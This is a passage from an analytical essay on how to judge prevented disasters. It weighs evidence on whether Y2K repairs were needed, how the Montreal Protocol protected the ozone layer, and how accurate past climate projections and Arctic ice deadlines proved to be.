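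Two-digit years cause trouble when a program compares dates or subtracts one from another. In 1992 a 104-year-old American, Mary Bandar, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because a program had subtracted her birth year, "88", from "92" and got 4. From January 2000, a program could make a similar mistake about anybody's age, or about whether a bank card had expired.

Programmers knew how to fix two-digit years. They could expand every year to four digits, or use a cheaper method called windowing, in which the program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and all other years as the 1900s. The difficulty was finding every place in millions of lines of code where a date mattered. Engineers knew much less about embedded systems, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and power stations, and the most frightening forecasts depended on those systems failing.

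### What people predicted

John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's Y2K effort, maintained that the world as we knew it would have ended if nobody had done more than they had by early 1998. People did a great deal more, so the condition of his forecast was never met, and the absence of the predicted failures in January 2000 can't directly refute it.

Officials' forecasts of what would actually happen were much milder, at least by 1999. In its report that year, the Senate committee thought telephone customers were more likely to have trouble with their bills than to lose their dial tone. Late in the year, E-Commerce Times reported that the UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center expected many errors with a "moderate" combined effect. Officials had been less sure in June 1998, when the Senate committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said he did not know whether to expect "a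 bump in the road" or a worldwide recession (quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*).

Popular predictions went much further. Some people expected civilisation to end and stored tinned food and bottled water, and a few religious writers welcomed the prospect. Market researchers' predictions fell in between. Forrester predicted serious failures in essential systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT. The survivalists' prediction was unconditional and had a date, so it was proved false in the first days of January.

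Many officials also wrongly thought that countries which had done little to prepare would suffer, and this mistake matters more for judging the repairs. Taskforce 2000, a British body set up to raise awareness of the problem, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some places.

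### What it cost and what went wrong

Nobody knows how much the world spent preparing for Y2K. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the closing report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites estimates of $500 billion from a *Newsweek* journalist and $320 billion from the research firm IDC, which put the American share at $134 billion. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion. According to InformIT, the consultancy Gartner and others had predicted before the event that the world would spend roughly two-thirds of a trillion dollars. Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work, gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion and warns that the evidence for it is poor. Some of the money bought equipment that companies would have needed soon anyway.

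Hundreds of faults did appear. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, made $50 million in payments one day late. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. A few days before the new year, card machines supplied by the British bank HSBC began to reject valid cards, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

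The worst known case went undetected for months. From 4 January to 24 May 2000, a computer at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so underestimated their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It gave 150 women wrong results. Four of them had babies with the condition, and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. Staff had noticed that the results looked odd, but attributed this to a different mix of patients. It would have been wrong to conclude in February that Y2K had harmed nobody, because a fault like this was unlikely to be detected.

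### The preparedness paradox

People who defend the repairs often appeal to the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation makes a danger look unreal. This sense became common during the Covid-19 pandemic. The American general Omar Bradley used the phrase differently in 1949, when he told a congressional committee that the military faced a "preparedness paradox". He meant that the country needed expensive forces but could bankrupt itself by paying for them.

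People can make the mistake the paradox describes, but that is no evidence that Y2K's critics have made it. A consultant who had sold useless repairs could accuse doubters of the same mistake. Managers also had reasons to overspend. The Australian economist John Quiggin points out that anyone who argued against a full programme of repairs would take the blame for a failure, while anyone who argued for one could credit it if nothing went wrong. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he adds that the threat of lawsuits made this imbalance worse in English-speaking countries.

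The claim that repairs prevented the damage can still be tested. If it is true, places that did fewer repairs should have suffered more than otherwise similar places that did more. If the danger was never serious, they should have done about as well. Researchers studying the ozone layer had only one atmosphere, so they had to model what would have happened without action, but for Y2K there were real groups to compare.

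### How the less prepared fared

| Group | Preparation | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The national Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs covered only critical systems | Court computers failed in Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari lost its data for 1999 |
| Russia | Spent less per person than the United States | Telephone switches failed in two areas, and a broken boiler pump left 8,900 people without heat |
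| South Korea | Often grouped with Italy and Russia, but not among the low spenders the Senate committee named | About 900 families lost their heating, and a court summoned 170 people to appear in January 1900 |
| Small firms in the United States | Surveys found many of them unready | Relatively few reports of failure |
| Schools | Many made no repairs | Few problems or none, according to Quiggin |

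*Telecom Italia bills for 1900*, in The Irish Times, reported that Italy's telephone company also sent out a bill for the first two months of 1900, which the company called an isolated error. Forecasters had expected more serious failures. Gartner had estimated that 66% of companies in the least-prepared countries would see at least one essential system fail, according to Kaye (1999) in *PC Update Moving Towards the Millennium*, who counted Russia and China among those countries. The Senate committee found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

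Some of the committee's own data suggest that prevention reduced failures. In surveys it cites, about 5% of private firms in Britain had computer failures, while more than 15% of small businesses in France had faults in their finance, personnel or production systems. Britain had run a large national campaign, and Quiggin finds no official response on that scale outside the English-speaking countries. But the two figures cover different kinds of firm, and the committee could not verify them. Even if they are right, France still got through January without a crisis.

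### Quiggin's case against the repairs

Quiggin concludes from these comparisons that most of the money was wasted. He would have repaired the few systems that had to run continuously and fixed the rest only when they broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure". He argues that bugs are common and that offices already know how to cope with them.

Quiggin also thinks the evidence was available in time. Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as companies began financial years that ended in 2000 and programs started to handle later dates. That implies about twice as many in 2000. But he knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

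This is a good use of a missing precursor, but an estimate of zero is too confident. By the rule of three, seeing no failures in 1999 is still barely compatible with an expected number of three that year, which would mean five or six in 2000. Gartner also expected failures of embedded systems to cluster at the new year, so the lack of failures in 1999 was weaker evidence about power stations than about payrolls.

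The Senate committee disagreed and judged the spending necessary, arguing mainly from what people could have known beforehand. Testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced its members that the threat was real and that doing less would have been too dangerous. A precaution can be reasonable on the evidence available at the time even if it later proves unnecessary, so the committee and Quiggin could both be right, the committee about 1998 and Quiggin about much of the spending in late 1999.

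Neither side was neutral. The committee was assessing a campaign it had helped to lead, Thomas had sold Y2K services, and Quiggin had predicted in a newspaper in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. Quiggin complains that Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and then produced a 17-page report with no attempt to compare costs and benefits. In *Y2K*, which looks back after 25 years, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

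### Why the unprepared may have escaped

Defenders of the repairs reply that the comparison groups were not really unprepared. Small offices got much of their software from suppliers, and once a supplier had corrected a program, every customer could get the correction. Thomas thinks this rescued many who started late. Governments and companies also shared what they had learned. The telecoms company BT told operators in other countries which equipment needed work, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000).

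Repairs also became much cheaper. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of business code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Automated tools instead cut it to a few cents (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000). Countries that started late could do the same work for far less, so a small budget does not prove that a country did little.

It is unclear how little Italy did. The Center compared countries' 1999 spending per telephone line, using lines as a rough measure of how much a country relied on computers. The United States spent $195 per line and Italy $97. This comparison probably overstates Italy's relative effort, because the Americans had started years earlier. IDC's figure of $134 billion for the whole American effort comes to about $780 per line. If Italy did nearly all its work in 1999, it spent about an eighth as much per line, which is still not negligible.

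Quiggin answers the argument about shared repairs by pointing out that officials had told organisations to check huge numbers of individual devices, and nobody in Australia could check a lift in Milan. He also asks why Australia couldn't have waited for others to develop the tools if Italy could. Perhaps Australia could have, but not every country could, since somebody had to find the faults and build the tools first. Comparing Italy with Australia can show that Australia's extra spending bought little, but not what would have happened if everyone had waited.

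Another reply is that the less prepared countries had fewer old or interconnected systems that could fail. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that countries still relying on old mainframes should have had the worst problems. Neither side measured how much old code Italian organisations ran, and the Senate committee admitted that little was known about automation in other countries' infrastructure.

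Defenders also argue, with good evidence, that many faults went unreported because people repaired them quietly. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, and the public knew about almost none of them. Afterwards, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the Center's official website, although reliable news services had found many in those countries. But a fault that staff can repair before anyone notices is not the disaster people feared. The quiet repairs support the claim that the bug was widespread, but they also support Quiggin's policy of fixing things when they fail.

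### What the evidence supports

Some invented numbers show how much the argument about shared repairs matters. Suppose a reader considers three accounts equally likely at first. The chance that the least prepared countries would do as well as they did was 10% if each country's own repairs prevented serious failures, 70% if repairs made elsewhere also protected them, and 90% if the danger was never serious. After seeing how Italy and the others fared, the reader should give these accounts probabilities of about 6%, 41% and 53%. The comparison almost rules out the first account but barely separates shared protection from a false alarm.

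The best way to test whether repairs prevented Y2K failures is to compare users of the same product who did and didn't install the repair. Merchants who had not installed a free update to the payment software CyberCash charged customers more than once for the same purchase. A trucking firm in Portland that skipped an update lost access to its accounts, and lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings in Kazakhstan for the same reason. Several countries that ignored advice from Britain's Met Office about their weather equipment also had failures. These cases support the claim that repairs prevented faults, but also show that many of the prevented faults would have been minor.

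Engineers could also test a system by setting its clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. A Swedish nuclear operator tried it in 1998, and the computers shut the reactor down. Such tests show roughly what an unrepaired system would have done on the day, but not how long the staff would have needed to get it running again.

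Test results were evidence against the worst fears about embedded systems. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in only about three. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts had projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had reduced the estimate to 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower.

Y2K therefore has no single explanation. The early forecasts about embedded chips were mostly wrong. The danger to large business systems that relied on dates was real, and repairs removed much of it. Quiggin makes a strong case that many small organisations, and probably many departments of large ones, could have waited for things to break. Nobody has shown what share of the total spending they accounted for, so his claim that most of the money was wasted is plausible but unproven.

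### Why the silence meant so much

Unlike most dangers, Y2K had a fixed date. Any chip that was going to fail at the change of year would have done so at midnight, and most business programs had processed the new dates by the end of their first monthly, quarterly and annual accounts. Gartner expected failures to peak in mid-2000 and a few to linger until 2003. As those months passed without a disaster, it stopped being plausible that one was still to come. Governments closed programmes that they had meant to run for years.

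They could do so without deciding whether the repairs had been essential or wasteful. Little danger remained either way, because a program with four-digit years stays repaired after the programmers leave.

The exceptions were the temporary repairs. Some organisations had turned their clocks back, and others had used windowing, which fails once the date passes the end of the chosen window. A program that reads 19 as 2019 and 20 as 1920 could run correctly through January 2000 and fail in January 2020. Thomas warned in 2017 that nobody knew how many such systems were still in use.

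## The ozone layer: a harm stopped and measured

The ozone layer, some 15 to 30 kilometres up in the stratosphere, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that burns skin and can cause cancer. In the 1970s chemists warned that industrial gases would destroy part of the layer. An international treaty to restrict the gases came into force in 1989, and most of the loss that scientists feared has not happened.

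Ozone scientists could not compare against a less protected group, as the researchers who studied Y2K could. But they could measure the steps by which the gases cause the damage, and they had predicted most of those steps. This gives them much better grounds for saying that people prevented the harm.

### Ten years of changing estimates

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what became of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in spray cans, fridges and foam. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland argued that they would therefore drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom could then destroy ozone in two steps:

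Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it into a harmless compound.

The size of the eventual loss depended on the speeds of dozens of chemical reactions, and chemists had measured some of them badly. The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would lose in the long run if people kept releasing CFCs at about the current rate. The estimates were about 7% in 1976, more than 16% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. Most of the changes came from new laboratory measurements of reaction speeds. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but the case for further restrictions looked weaker with each lower estimate.

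By 1984, ten years after the warning, nobody had measured a clear worldwide fall in ozone. This was weak evidence against the theory, because the models predicted that the loss by then would be too small to distinguish from natural variation. The lower estimates of ozone loss were better evidence, and a reasonable reader would have worried less in 1984 than in 1979. But those estimates came from models that included much the same reactions. The range of 2% to 4% accounted for uncertainty about the speed of those reactions, but not for the possible effects of any missing reaction.

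### The hole over Antarctica

In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay had been falling sharply each October, the Antarctic spring, from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. (At ground-level temperature and pressure, 100 units of ozone would make a layer one millimetre thick.) A third of the ozone above the station was disappearing every spring. A year before the report, the Academy had forecast an eventual worldwide loss of 2% to 4%.

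A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values. The software that processed its data flagged very low readings as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out. So for a few years, almost nobody knew that part of the harm had already arrived.

The models had missed the hole because they included only reactions between gases. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is in two compounds that don't destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, and as gases these two hardly react with each other. In the Antarctic winter, however, the stratosphere cools below about −78 °C and thin clouds form. The two compounds react quickly on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which builds up in the dark. When the sun returns, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy much of the ozone within weeks.

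The second step of Molina and Rowland's cycle needs loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce at the height where the hole forms. Over Antarctica there is so much chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations) that its molecules pair up instead, and sunlight then breaks the pairs down and frees the chlorine. Because two molecules must meet to form a pair, doubling the amount of chlorine monoxide makes pairs form four times as fast.

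These details make the hole rather like a threshold risk. Little ozone is lost without the clouds, and once they form, the loss grows faster than the amount of chlorine. CFCs had been building up for decades while spring ozone over Halley Bay looked normal, so a record that stopped in the early 1970s would have shown no sign of the hole. The hole also opened between about 12 and 20 kilometres up, whereas models had predicted that chlorine would do most of its damage near 40 kilometres.

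Scientists at first had three theories about what caused the ozone hole. Some thought that chlorine was destroying the ozone. Others thought that a peak in solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone, or that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole to test these theories. They found very little nitrogen oxide, no sign of the rising air, and chlorine monoxide at a hundred or more times its normal level, climbing steeply just where ozone dropped. All three theories explained the missing ozone, but only the chlorine theory predicted those measurements.

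### Why recovery takes so long

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while the aircraft were still flying and before anyone had settled the cause of the hole. The treaty came into force in January 1989. At first it only required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and developing countries could increase theirs for a time. *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (*Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, 2026) lists the later changes. In 1990 the parties tightened the schedule, added ten more CFCs and two other chemicals, and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay. They tightened it again in 1992, 1997 and 1999. By November 2026 the world had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

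The later changes mattered because of simple arithmetic. The amount of a long-lived gas in the air changes each year by:

change = emissions − (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

CFC-12, one of the most common CFCs, has a lifetime of about 100 years, so natural processes remove only about 1% of it each year. In the 1980s, emissions added far more than that annually, so halving them would have slowed the build-up without stopping it. Even if all emissions had stopped at once, half of the CFC-12 would have remained about 70 years later. Emissions fell more slowly than that because old fridges and foams go on leaking.

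The chemicals therefore kept accumulating over Antarctica until about 2000. They have since fallen roughly a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The largest hole on record opened on 9 September 2000, almost thirteen years after governments adopted the treaty. Anyone judging the treaty by the size of the hole that day would have called it a failure, although the theory behind the treaty predicted a long delay.

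WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a joint scientific assessment every four years. In the 2022 edition, they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept to the policies then in place. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the American agency for weather and oceans.

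### The world avoided

To estimate what the treaty prevented, scientists simulate an atmosphere in which nobody restricted the gases. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) used a model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another, and assumed that production of the gases grew by 3% a year. Compared with 1980, the simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Severe losses near the poles occurred year-round rather than only in spring. By 2060, the skin-burning power of summer sunlight in the northern mid-latitudes had more than doubled.

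In the simulation, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed level until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. Rising air had slowly cooled the region until the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole could begin there too. Anyone measuring ozone only in that region would have recorded more than seventy years without harm before the collapse.

In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, Young, Harper and colleagues (2021) linked models of ozone, plant growth, the carbon cycle and climate, and also assumed that CFC use would grow by 3% a year. In their simulation, ultraviolet light harmful to living things rose by about 400% over the century. It stunted plants so badly that vegetation and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the century's end, and the extra carbon dioxide in the air added 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming. CFCs are also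 powerful greenhouse gases. CEEDS's *The beneficial climate impact of the Montreal Protocol through protecting plants* puts the total avoided warming by 2100 at 2.5 °C, of which 1.7 °C comes from the chemicals' own greenhouse effect.

In a 2020 report, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol and its amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer, and 2.3 million deaths from it, among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Most of those cases would have occurred in the future, but people have already avoided some of the exposure. Without the treaty, the UV Index used in weather forecasts would have risen by up to 20% between 1996 and 2020 in the regions where most people live, according to *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health*.

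### How far to trust a simulated world

These figures depend on physics and chemistry, which scientists can test, and on untestable guesses about what people would have done. The guess about growth makes a large difference. At 3% a year, production would have grown tenfold from 1987 to 2065, while at 1% it would have little more than doubled.

Governments would also probably have acted before two thirds of the ozone layer disappeared. Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming* reports Young's hope that the world would never have reached the catastrophe in the simulation. A more realistic alternative to the 1987 treaty is a treaty in 1995 or 2010, after more damage. In that case, the Protocol deserves credit only for the damage avoided by acting early rather than late. That could still be a large amount, because the gases last so long that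 ozone loss would have continued for decades after a late treaty. But nobody can calculate it without guessing when governments would have acted.

The skin cancer estimate has a similar weakness. If the sun had burned people twice as fast, many would have covered up or stayed indoors, so the number of extra cancers depends on their habits as well as on the ozone.

Simulations become less reliable the further they move from ozone itself. Nobody has seen how forests grow under five times the normal ultraviolet light, and a UN panel's 2021 update, *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion*, warns that the estimates for plants and warming are highly uncertain. How much warming the CFCs themselves would have caused is also uncertain. Ozone loss cools the Earth slightly, which offsets part of the CFCs' greenhouse effect, and *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*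 notes that models reproduce this cooling poorly.

None of this does much to support the view that the danger was imaginary. Doubts about growth rates and human behaviour make it less certain how much ozone the world would have lost, and by what date. Whether chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone is a separate question, which scientists have tested in the real atmosphere.

### Checking each step

The case for the Protocol does not depend on the preparedness paradox. It rests on intermediate measurements, which could each have gone against it.

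| Step | What the theory predicted | What scientists measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine destroys the ozone | High chlorine monoxide wherever the hole is | Aircraft found it there in 1987 |
| Cuts in production reduce the chemicals | A peak, then a slow decline over decades | A peak over Antarctica around 2000, then a fall of about a third of the way back |
| Less chlorine means less ozone loss | Smaller holes that form later in the season, with large swings due to weather | Later holes in recent years; a small hole in 2025 and a large one in 2026 |
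| The layer recovers | A return to 1980 levels between about 2040 and 2066 | Too early to tell |

The third row needs careful reading because the size of the hole varies so much with the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). NOAA (2026) reported in November that the next year's hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Treating the 2025 hole as proof of recovery would mean treating the 2026 hole as evidence against it, but neither year is strong evidence.

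Scientists can partly separate the effects of chemistry from those of weather. In 2026 the polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, was unusually large, and so was the area cold enough for the clouds. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimated that the same weather with the chlorine levels of 2000 would have produced a hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger. The hole's average area was 25 million square kilometres. His estimate is also a modelled counterfactual, but a far more modest one than a simulation of 2065, because it changes only the chlorine level, and to one that scientists have observed.

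Timing is a useful sign because less chlorine takes longer to destroy a given amount of ozone, so the hole should form later in the season. Newman says this has been happening, although WMO recorded a relatively early start to the losses in 2025.

Some invented numbers show how several moderate checks can combine into a strong one. Suppose a reader compares the chlorine theory with the view that the hole was natural. Under the chlorine theory, the probability is 90% for the aircraft measurements, 80% for an end to the worsening soon after the chemicals peaked, and 70% for later holes. Under the rival view, the probabilities are 10%, 20% and 30%. If the three results are independent under each view, their joint probability is about 50% under the chlorine theory and 0.6% under its rival, a likelihood ratio of 84 to 1. The last two checks are probably not fully independent, since unusual weather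 could affect both, so the real ratio would be lower. But the ozone layer's survival alone would have given a ratio close to 1.

### When the chemicals stopped falling on schedule

The same measurements can show that prevention is failing. CFC-11, which manufacturers used to blow foam, has a lifetime of about 50 years, and countries had reported almost no production of it since 2010. Scientists could therefore calculate how fast its concentration in the atmosphere should fall. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Natural removal had not changed enough to explain this, so people must have been releasing more of it.

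Monitoring stations in East Asia helped researchers trace part of the new emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, where factories were probably making and using the gas again. By 2019 emissions had dropped back, soon enough to avoid a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Researchers would have taken far longer to discover the problem by measuring ozone alone. WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin No. 3* (2025) explains that changes in the winds cause most of the year-to-year variation in ozone and can mask the long-term trend.

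An exemption in the Protocol has allowed a slower leak. Companies may use the banned substances as feedstocks, the raw material for other chemicals, because the negotiators expected such use to decline and only 0.5% of the material to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study that found feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% of the material escapes. At current rates, this would delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. That implies an original date of 2066, much later than the 2040 that the 2022 assessment gave for most of the world. The two seem to define recovery differently, so the length of the delay is more useful than the date.

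Both discoveries depended on instruments that somebody has to pay for. WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November the parties to the Protocol met in Kigali and discussed new stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them. With fewer stations, a factory that started making CFC-11 again would be more likely to go unnoticed, and a report of zero production would be weaker evidence that nobody was making it.

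## Climate change: slow projections and failed deadlines

Much of the warming that climate scientists predicted has occurred. People still cite climate change as a series of failed predictions, mainly because a few claims that gave specific dates turned out badly wrong. How fair this is depends on which statements they count.

Climate scientists publish projections of how fast the world will warm as greenhouse gases build up, and anyone can check these against measured temperatures. Some scientists and politicians have also claimed that a particular disaster, such as the loss of the Arctic's summer ice, would happen by a particular year. Some researchers also warn of threshold risks called tipping points, where part of the climate would shift to a very different state once warming passed a certain level.

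### Why warming lags emissions

Carbon dioxide builds up in the air much as CFCs did, so its effect depends on decades of past emissions. Scientists measure that effect as forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. Forcing does not warm the surface at once, because most of the extra heat goes into the oceans. In the simplest model:

rate of warming = (forcing − extra heat the warmer planet gives off) ÷ heat capacity

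If the forcing rose and then stayed constant, the surface would keep warming, more and more slowly, until the planet gave off as much extra heat as the gases trapped. This takes a very long time because the oceans can absorb so much heat. The temperature in any year therefore understates the warming that the gases already in the air would eventually cause if their concentrations stayed the same.

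### Seventeen old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Three of the projections came from the first reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Ten of the 17 matched observed warming to within the margin of error, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

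A projection can miss because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than it assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues worked out how much each model warmed per unit of forcing, and expressed this as the warming implied by a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. The same calculation for the real world used observed temperatures and estimates of the actual forcing. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched the real-world result.

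Forecasters could easily abuse such an adjustment to excuse any failure, but here it also exposed a false success. Five of the seven projections that had missed now matched, while one from 1970 that had matched no longer did. Several 1970s models ignored how oceans delay warming, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both with and without the adjustment.

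A wide margin of error, which the more recent projections have, makes "matched" a lenient standard. The team also had some interest in the result, because one member, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute that produced the most famous projection on the list. But they published their code and data, so critics can check the calculations. The projections from the 1970s are the most impressive, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for several decades, and anyone who extended that trend would have got the direction wrong.

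### Hansen's three scenarios

In 1988 James Hansen presented a now famous climate projection to the US Congress. He and his colleagues had run a model with three different assumptions about future emissions, and he called one of these, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible.

| Scenario | Assumption | Forcing compared with what happened | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
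|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High emissions | Grew 97% faster | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | Middle course | Grew 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Drastic cuts | Roughly constant after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than the world experienced. If warming is roughly proportional to forcing, the mistaken inputs explain a factor of 1.27. That leaves 1.54 ÷ 1.27, or about 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for the forcing it received. Some of that excess arises because the model's figures are air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperatures at sea, which makes modeled warming look about 7% too high. The rest may be a real error. Hansen's model would eventually warm by 4.2 °C if carbon dioxide doubled, and RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, suggests that 3.6 °C would probably have fitted better.

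The inputs therefore caused rather more than half of the miss, and the remaining error falls within the uncertainty. Calling the physics exactly right would be too generous, but rejecting it because of the 54% would be a bigger mistake.

The forcing in Scenario B was too high mainly because Hansen overestimated methane and halocarbons, the group of chemicals that includes CFCs. The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, so governments prevented part of the warming that Scenario B projected.

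Scenario C did best on temperature alone, although nobody made the drastic cuts it assumed. It scored worst on warming per unit of forcing, partly because the method breaks down when forcing stops rising. The simulated oceans were still warming in response to earlier forcing, so the temperature kept rising and the ratio came out too high.

Forecasters can fairly blame a wrong forecast on its inputs only if they stated those inputs beforehand and someone can measure their actual values. Hansen's projections, which were in effect conditional forecasts, meet both requirements.

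### The Arctic deadlines

Arctic sea ice shrinks each summer to a minimum in September. Scientists usually call the Arctic Ocean ice-free, or nearly so, when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remain. The minimum fell to a record low in 2007, and a few people began to predict that the summer ice would soon be gone.

Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, told a conference in December 2007 that Arctic summers could be ice-free within five or six years, according to a BBC report quoted by Snopes. Al Gore, the former US vice-president, had mentioned the forthcoming talk in his Nobel Peace Prize speech that week, saying that the ice could go in as little as seven years. Two years later Gore said that some models gave a 75% chance that the Arctic would be ice-free in some summer months within five to seven years. He cited Maslowski, who denied having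 said anything so specific, according to Fabius Maximus' *5 years later* (2014). Peter Wadhams of Cambridge University predicted that the ice would be gone by 2015, and was still confident of this in 2014.

The predictions were wrong by a wide margin. *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026), from NSIDC, the American data centre that tracks the ice, reports a minimum of 4.60 million square kilometres in September 2026.

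Maslowski's paper was more careful than the headlines. In *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice*, Maslowski, Clement Kinney and colleagues (2012) calculated that the ice would nearly vanish by "2016 ± 3 years" if its volume kept falling at the recent rate. Ahmed (2013), writing in The Guardian, quotes the next sentence, which calls this a lower bound on the likely dates. Read literally, a lower bound does not fail because the ice lasts longer, but Wadhams did not qualify his prediction in this way.

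Both men had extended a line or curve through past estimates of ice volume or thickness, without simulating the ice itself. In *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!*, Gavin Schmidt (2025) recalls asking Wadhams at a 2014 workshop whether his curve had any physical basis, and being told it did not. The same method gave very different dates when applied to ice area.

Schmidt also says that almost everyone in the field was unconvinced from the start. That is one participant's memory, but reports from the time support it. Carbon Brief's *Could Arctic summers be sea ice free in three years time?* found only a handful of scientists who thought the ice could disappear within a few years. Overland and Wang (2013), in *When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?*, compared three ways of forecasting the date. They got 2020 or earlier by extending the trend in ice volume;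 2030, give or take ten years, by assuming several more sudden melts; and 2040 or later from climate models.

Mainstream scientists had made the opposite mistake and projected too slow a melt. In 2007 the IPCC's worst case was an ice-free summer by the end of the century, according to Carbon Brief's *Do we know when the Arctic will be sea ice free?*, and within two years the melting had far outpaced the models. This made the early dates seem more credible than they were. Good evidence that the models were too slow did not make a curve without physics a good replacement.

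The ice's survival is strong evidence against the early dates and weak evidence against later ones. *How Soon Will We See a Sea-Ice-Free Summer Arctic?* mentions an estimate of 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, that estimate implied an 86% chance of no ice-free summer by 2026. A forecast of "2016 ± 3 years", if it meant a best guess and a standard deviation, would have implied less than one chance in a thousand of the same outcome. The ice's survival therefore favours the 2037 estimate over that forecast by more than 800 to 1. It only slightly favours a model that put the loss at the end of the century, and so expected no ice-free summer yet, over the 2037 estimate.

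The failed deadlines are also a reason to trust Wadhams less on this subject, and to check what Gore's sources said. The missed dates have almost no bearing on whether greenhouse gases melt the ice. The 20 lowest ice minimums on record all occurred in the last 20 years.

### Short quiet periods

Sceptics of global warming have also drawn conclusions too early. In 2013 the IPCC reported that the surface had warmed by only about 0.05 °C per decade between 1998 and 2012, less than half the rate since 1951. Some commentators announced that global warming had stopped.

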